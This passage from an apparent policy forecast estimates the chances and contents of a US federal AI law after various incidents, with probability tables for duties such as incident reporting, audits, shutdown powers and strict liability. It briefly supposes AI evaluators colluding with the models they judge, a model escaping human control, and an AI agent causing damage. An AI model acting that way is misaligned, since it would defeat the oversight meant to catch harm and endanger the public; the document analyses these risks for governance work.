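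States would still act first, as California and New York did after the first suicides linked to chatbots, and the Federal Trade Commission could open an inquiry within weeks. A federal law would most likely impose familiar duties, such as providing parental controls, referring users to crisis services and removing harmful images. The main threat to the law would be that courts might strike it down. A duty to delete an image of an identifiable victim is easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a general duty to design a chatbot that does no harm.

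Much of this harm is ongoing and never becomes a single event that could trigger a scandal. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures to estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A lawsuit over one named child is far more likely to start a scandal, so the resulting law may cover little beyond that child's situation.

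### Which duties a law would contain

The next table gives the chance that a law would include each duty, assuming Congress passes one. The figures are judgements based on the 18 laws in the historical comparison and on current bills. One law could include several of these duties.

| Duty | After damage without deaths | After many deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 85% | 90% |
| Outside audit or testing | 60% | 75% |
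| Whistleblower protection | 45% | 50% |
| Power to halt a model | 45% | 70% |
| Strict liability | 10% | 20% |
| Approval before every release | 10% | 25% |

A reporting requirement is the safest prediction because it was the most common duty in the past and costs the government little. States have also tested it, and developers subject to their laws will already have paid for the staff and systems it requires. Audits are nearly as easy to add now that the largest companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors. Schiff wants the law to require independent monitors, so that no company can opt out.

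The current bills justify forecasting a higher chance of shutdown powers than the low one history alone would suggest. Hashim and colleagues compare the three most serious proposals, which are Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A separate Senate draft combined a power to block models with a duty of care and an override of state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The administration already stops models even though no statute clearly authorizes it to, so some companies may prefer a power with written limits and a right of appeal.

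Licensing goes further by keeping a model off the market until officials approve it, as the MONITOR Act proposes. Past legislators required approval before sale only where a precedent existed, and AI arguably gained one when the government held back models in June. But approval requires a capable agency. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a plan for compulsory government testing, warned that developers could release a model anyway if the testers missed their deadline. The drug law of 1938 had the same flaw. The institute also noted that only about five frontier developers exist, few enough for the government to test their models itself. Based on the figures above, the chance of a licensing law within two years is about 3% after damage without deaths and 14% after a mass-casualty event.

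Strict liability would need no new agency, because victims could sue without proving that the developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes applying it to incidents that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers who publish a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The argument for strict liability is that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the company. But a single judgment could bankrupt a developer, so the industry would resist it more than a reporting rule. It also would not address near misses.

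Narrower versions may be more likely to pass. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue (Faegre Drinker (2025)). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### When a duty would apply

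A reporting law with a badly written trigger can miss the kind of incident that prompted it. Gomez and colleagues built an eight-step test for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried it on ten cases. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. The test worked well on sudden, severe events with a clear cause. In a case involving a large number of sexual deepfakes, no single image was serious enough to qualify, and the test caught them only because one step groups related incidents.

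One group of researchers found that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, and assess incidents one at a time. The researchers propose requiring immediate reports of three events, even before any harm occurs: a model helping someone with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and loss of control of a model. The World Health Organization handles smallpox this way, requiring governments to report even one case. The approach is promising, though the same researchers designed the test and chose the cases.

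The June draft of the FRONTIER Act did not require catastrophic harm to come from a single incident (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), but the July bill does (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Many small attacks with the same cause could therefore fall below the bill's threshold.

A more ambitious proposal would act on a forecast before any incident happens. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving several AI evaluators read-only access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes, so that they can estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one to twelve months. If the estimated chance crossed a set threshold, development would pause until the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down.

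The proposal would allow action before a disaster, but the best models still forecast less well than superforecasters, and Abaluck leaves the threshold for later work. Evaluators might also collude with the models they judge. Congress is very unlikely to let such a forecast halt a company by itself, but it might let officials use one as evidence, since the SAFE AI Act would already allow limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

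LawAI instead suggests a trigger that would keep a law from taking effect until software can determine cheaply and accurately whether a model is covered, for example with error rates of at most 1% and a price of at most $10,000 per check. That might win over legislators who fear acting too early. But LawAI acknowledges that an official who disliked the law could delay it indefinitely by never certifying the software.

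### Objections to the forecast

AI may move too fast for these lags to be meaningful. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the law took the historical median of 20 months to pass, those measures would not be enforced until more than three years after the incident was exposed. Some employees of leading AI companies are also worried about the pace. In July, more than 1,300 of them asked the government to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

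Faster AI progress does not clearly make a law less likely, however. It could produce several incidents within one session of Congress, and a second shock can revive a stalled bill, as the WorldCom scandal did. Fast progress is a stronger reason to doubt that the law would still fit the technology when it took effect, and to expect executive action to matter more than statutes.

The first major event might also be too large to learn from. The 55% estimate assumes a functioning Congress and a disaster resembling those in the record, so it is not a useful guide to what would follow an engineered pandemic that kills millions or an AI that permanently escapes human control. LawAI's answer is "radical optionality", building the expertise, reporting channels and legal powers before anyone knows which will be needed. The historical cases are not evidence for or against this approach, because they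 include only disasters that governments survived.

National security secrecy could keep incidents from becoming scandals. The director of national intelligence chairs the White House task force, and the administration has kept its framework for releasing models secret. If developers report incidents only to officials who classify them, the public may never learn enough to demand a law. That would reduce the number of disclosure scandals without changing the odds that each one leads to a law. It would also make a scandal about government secrecy more likely.

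The most serious objection is that the historical cases may be the wrong ones. The starting rate combines four industries with very different records. Since 2000, none of the four data scandals led to a federal law within two years, compared with two of the four in finance. Adding one success and one failure to each record, a standard correction for small samples, gives rates of 17% and 50%. With the same multipliers, the chance of a law after an AI agent causes damage would be 21% if AI politics resembles data protection and 56% if it resembles finance. The 56% figure is outside the range given earlier, so that range understates the uncertainty.

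### What would change the estimates in 2027

Each development in the table changes one multiplier, and the percentages are the resulting two-year chances. The first column lists the unrounded starting figures.

| Type of incident | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Leak (21%) | A committee approves an AI whistleblower bill with votes from both parties: 26% | California or New York tightens its own disclosure law first: 17% |
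| Agent causes damage (29%) | The president endorses a bill on frontier developers: 40% | No committee votes on such a bill all year: 19% |
| Many deaths (55%) | Either chamber passes a bill on frontier developers: 65% | Leading developers oppose every bill that leaves state laws in place: 47% |
| Secret government use (16%) | Congress renews Section 702 only until 2028: 20% | Congress renews it for several years before March: 11% |
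| Children or consumers (37%) | House and Senate sponsors agree on one text: 47% | Congress passes a chatbot law before the incident: 23% |

The White House agreement will provide the earliest evidence. If the six companies hire auditors on time and publish the findings, pressure for a statute will ease. A missed deadline or an auditor's resignation would strengthen the case for making the pledges compulsory. Only one of the three main bills, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican sponsor, so a Republican senator's support for any of them would be more informative than another Democratic bill.

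Polls should barely change the estimates. Newsweek cites a survey in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, so public support has little room to grow.
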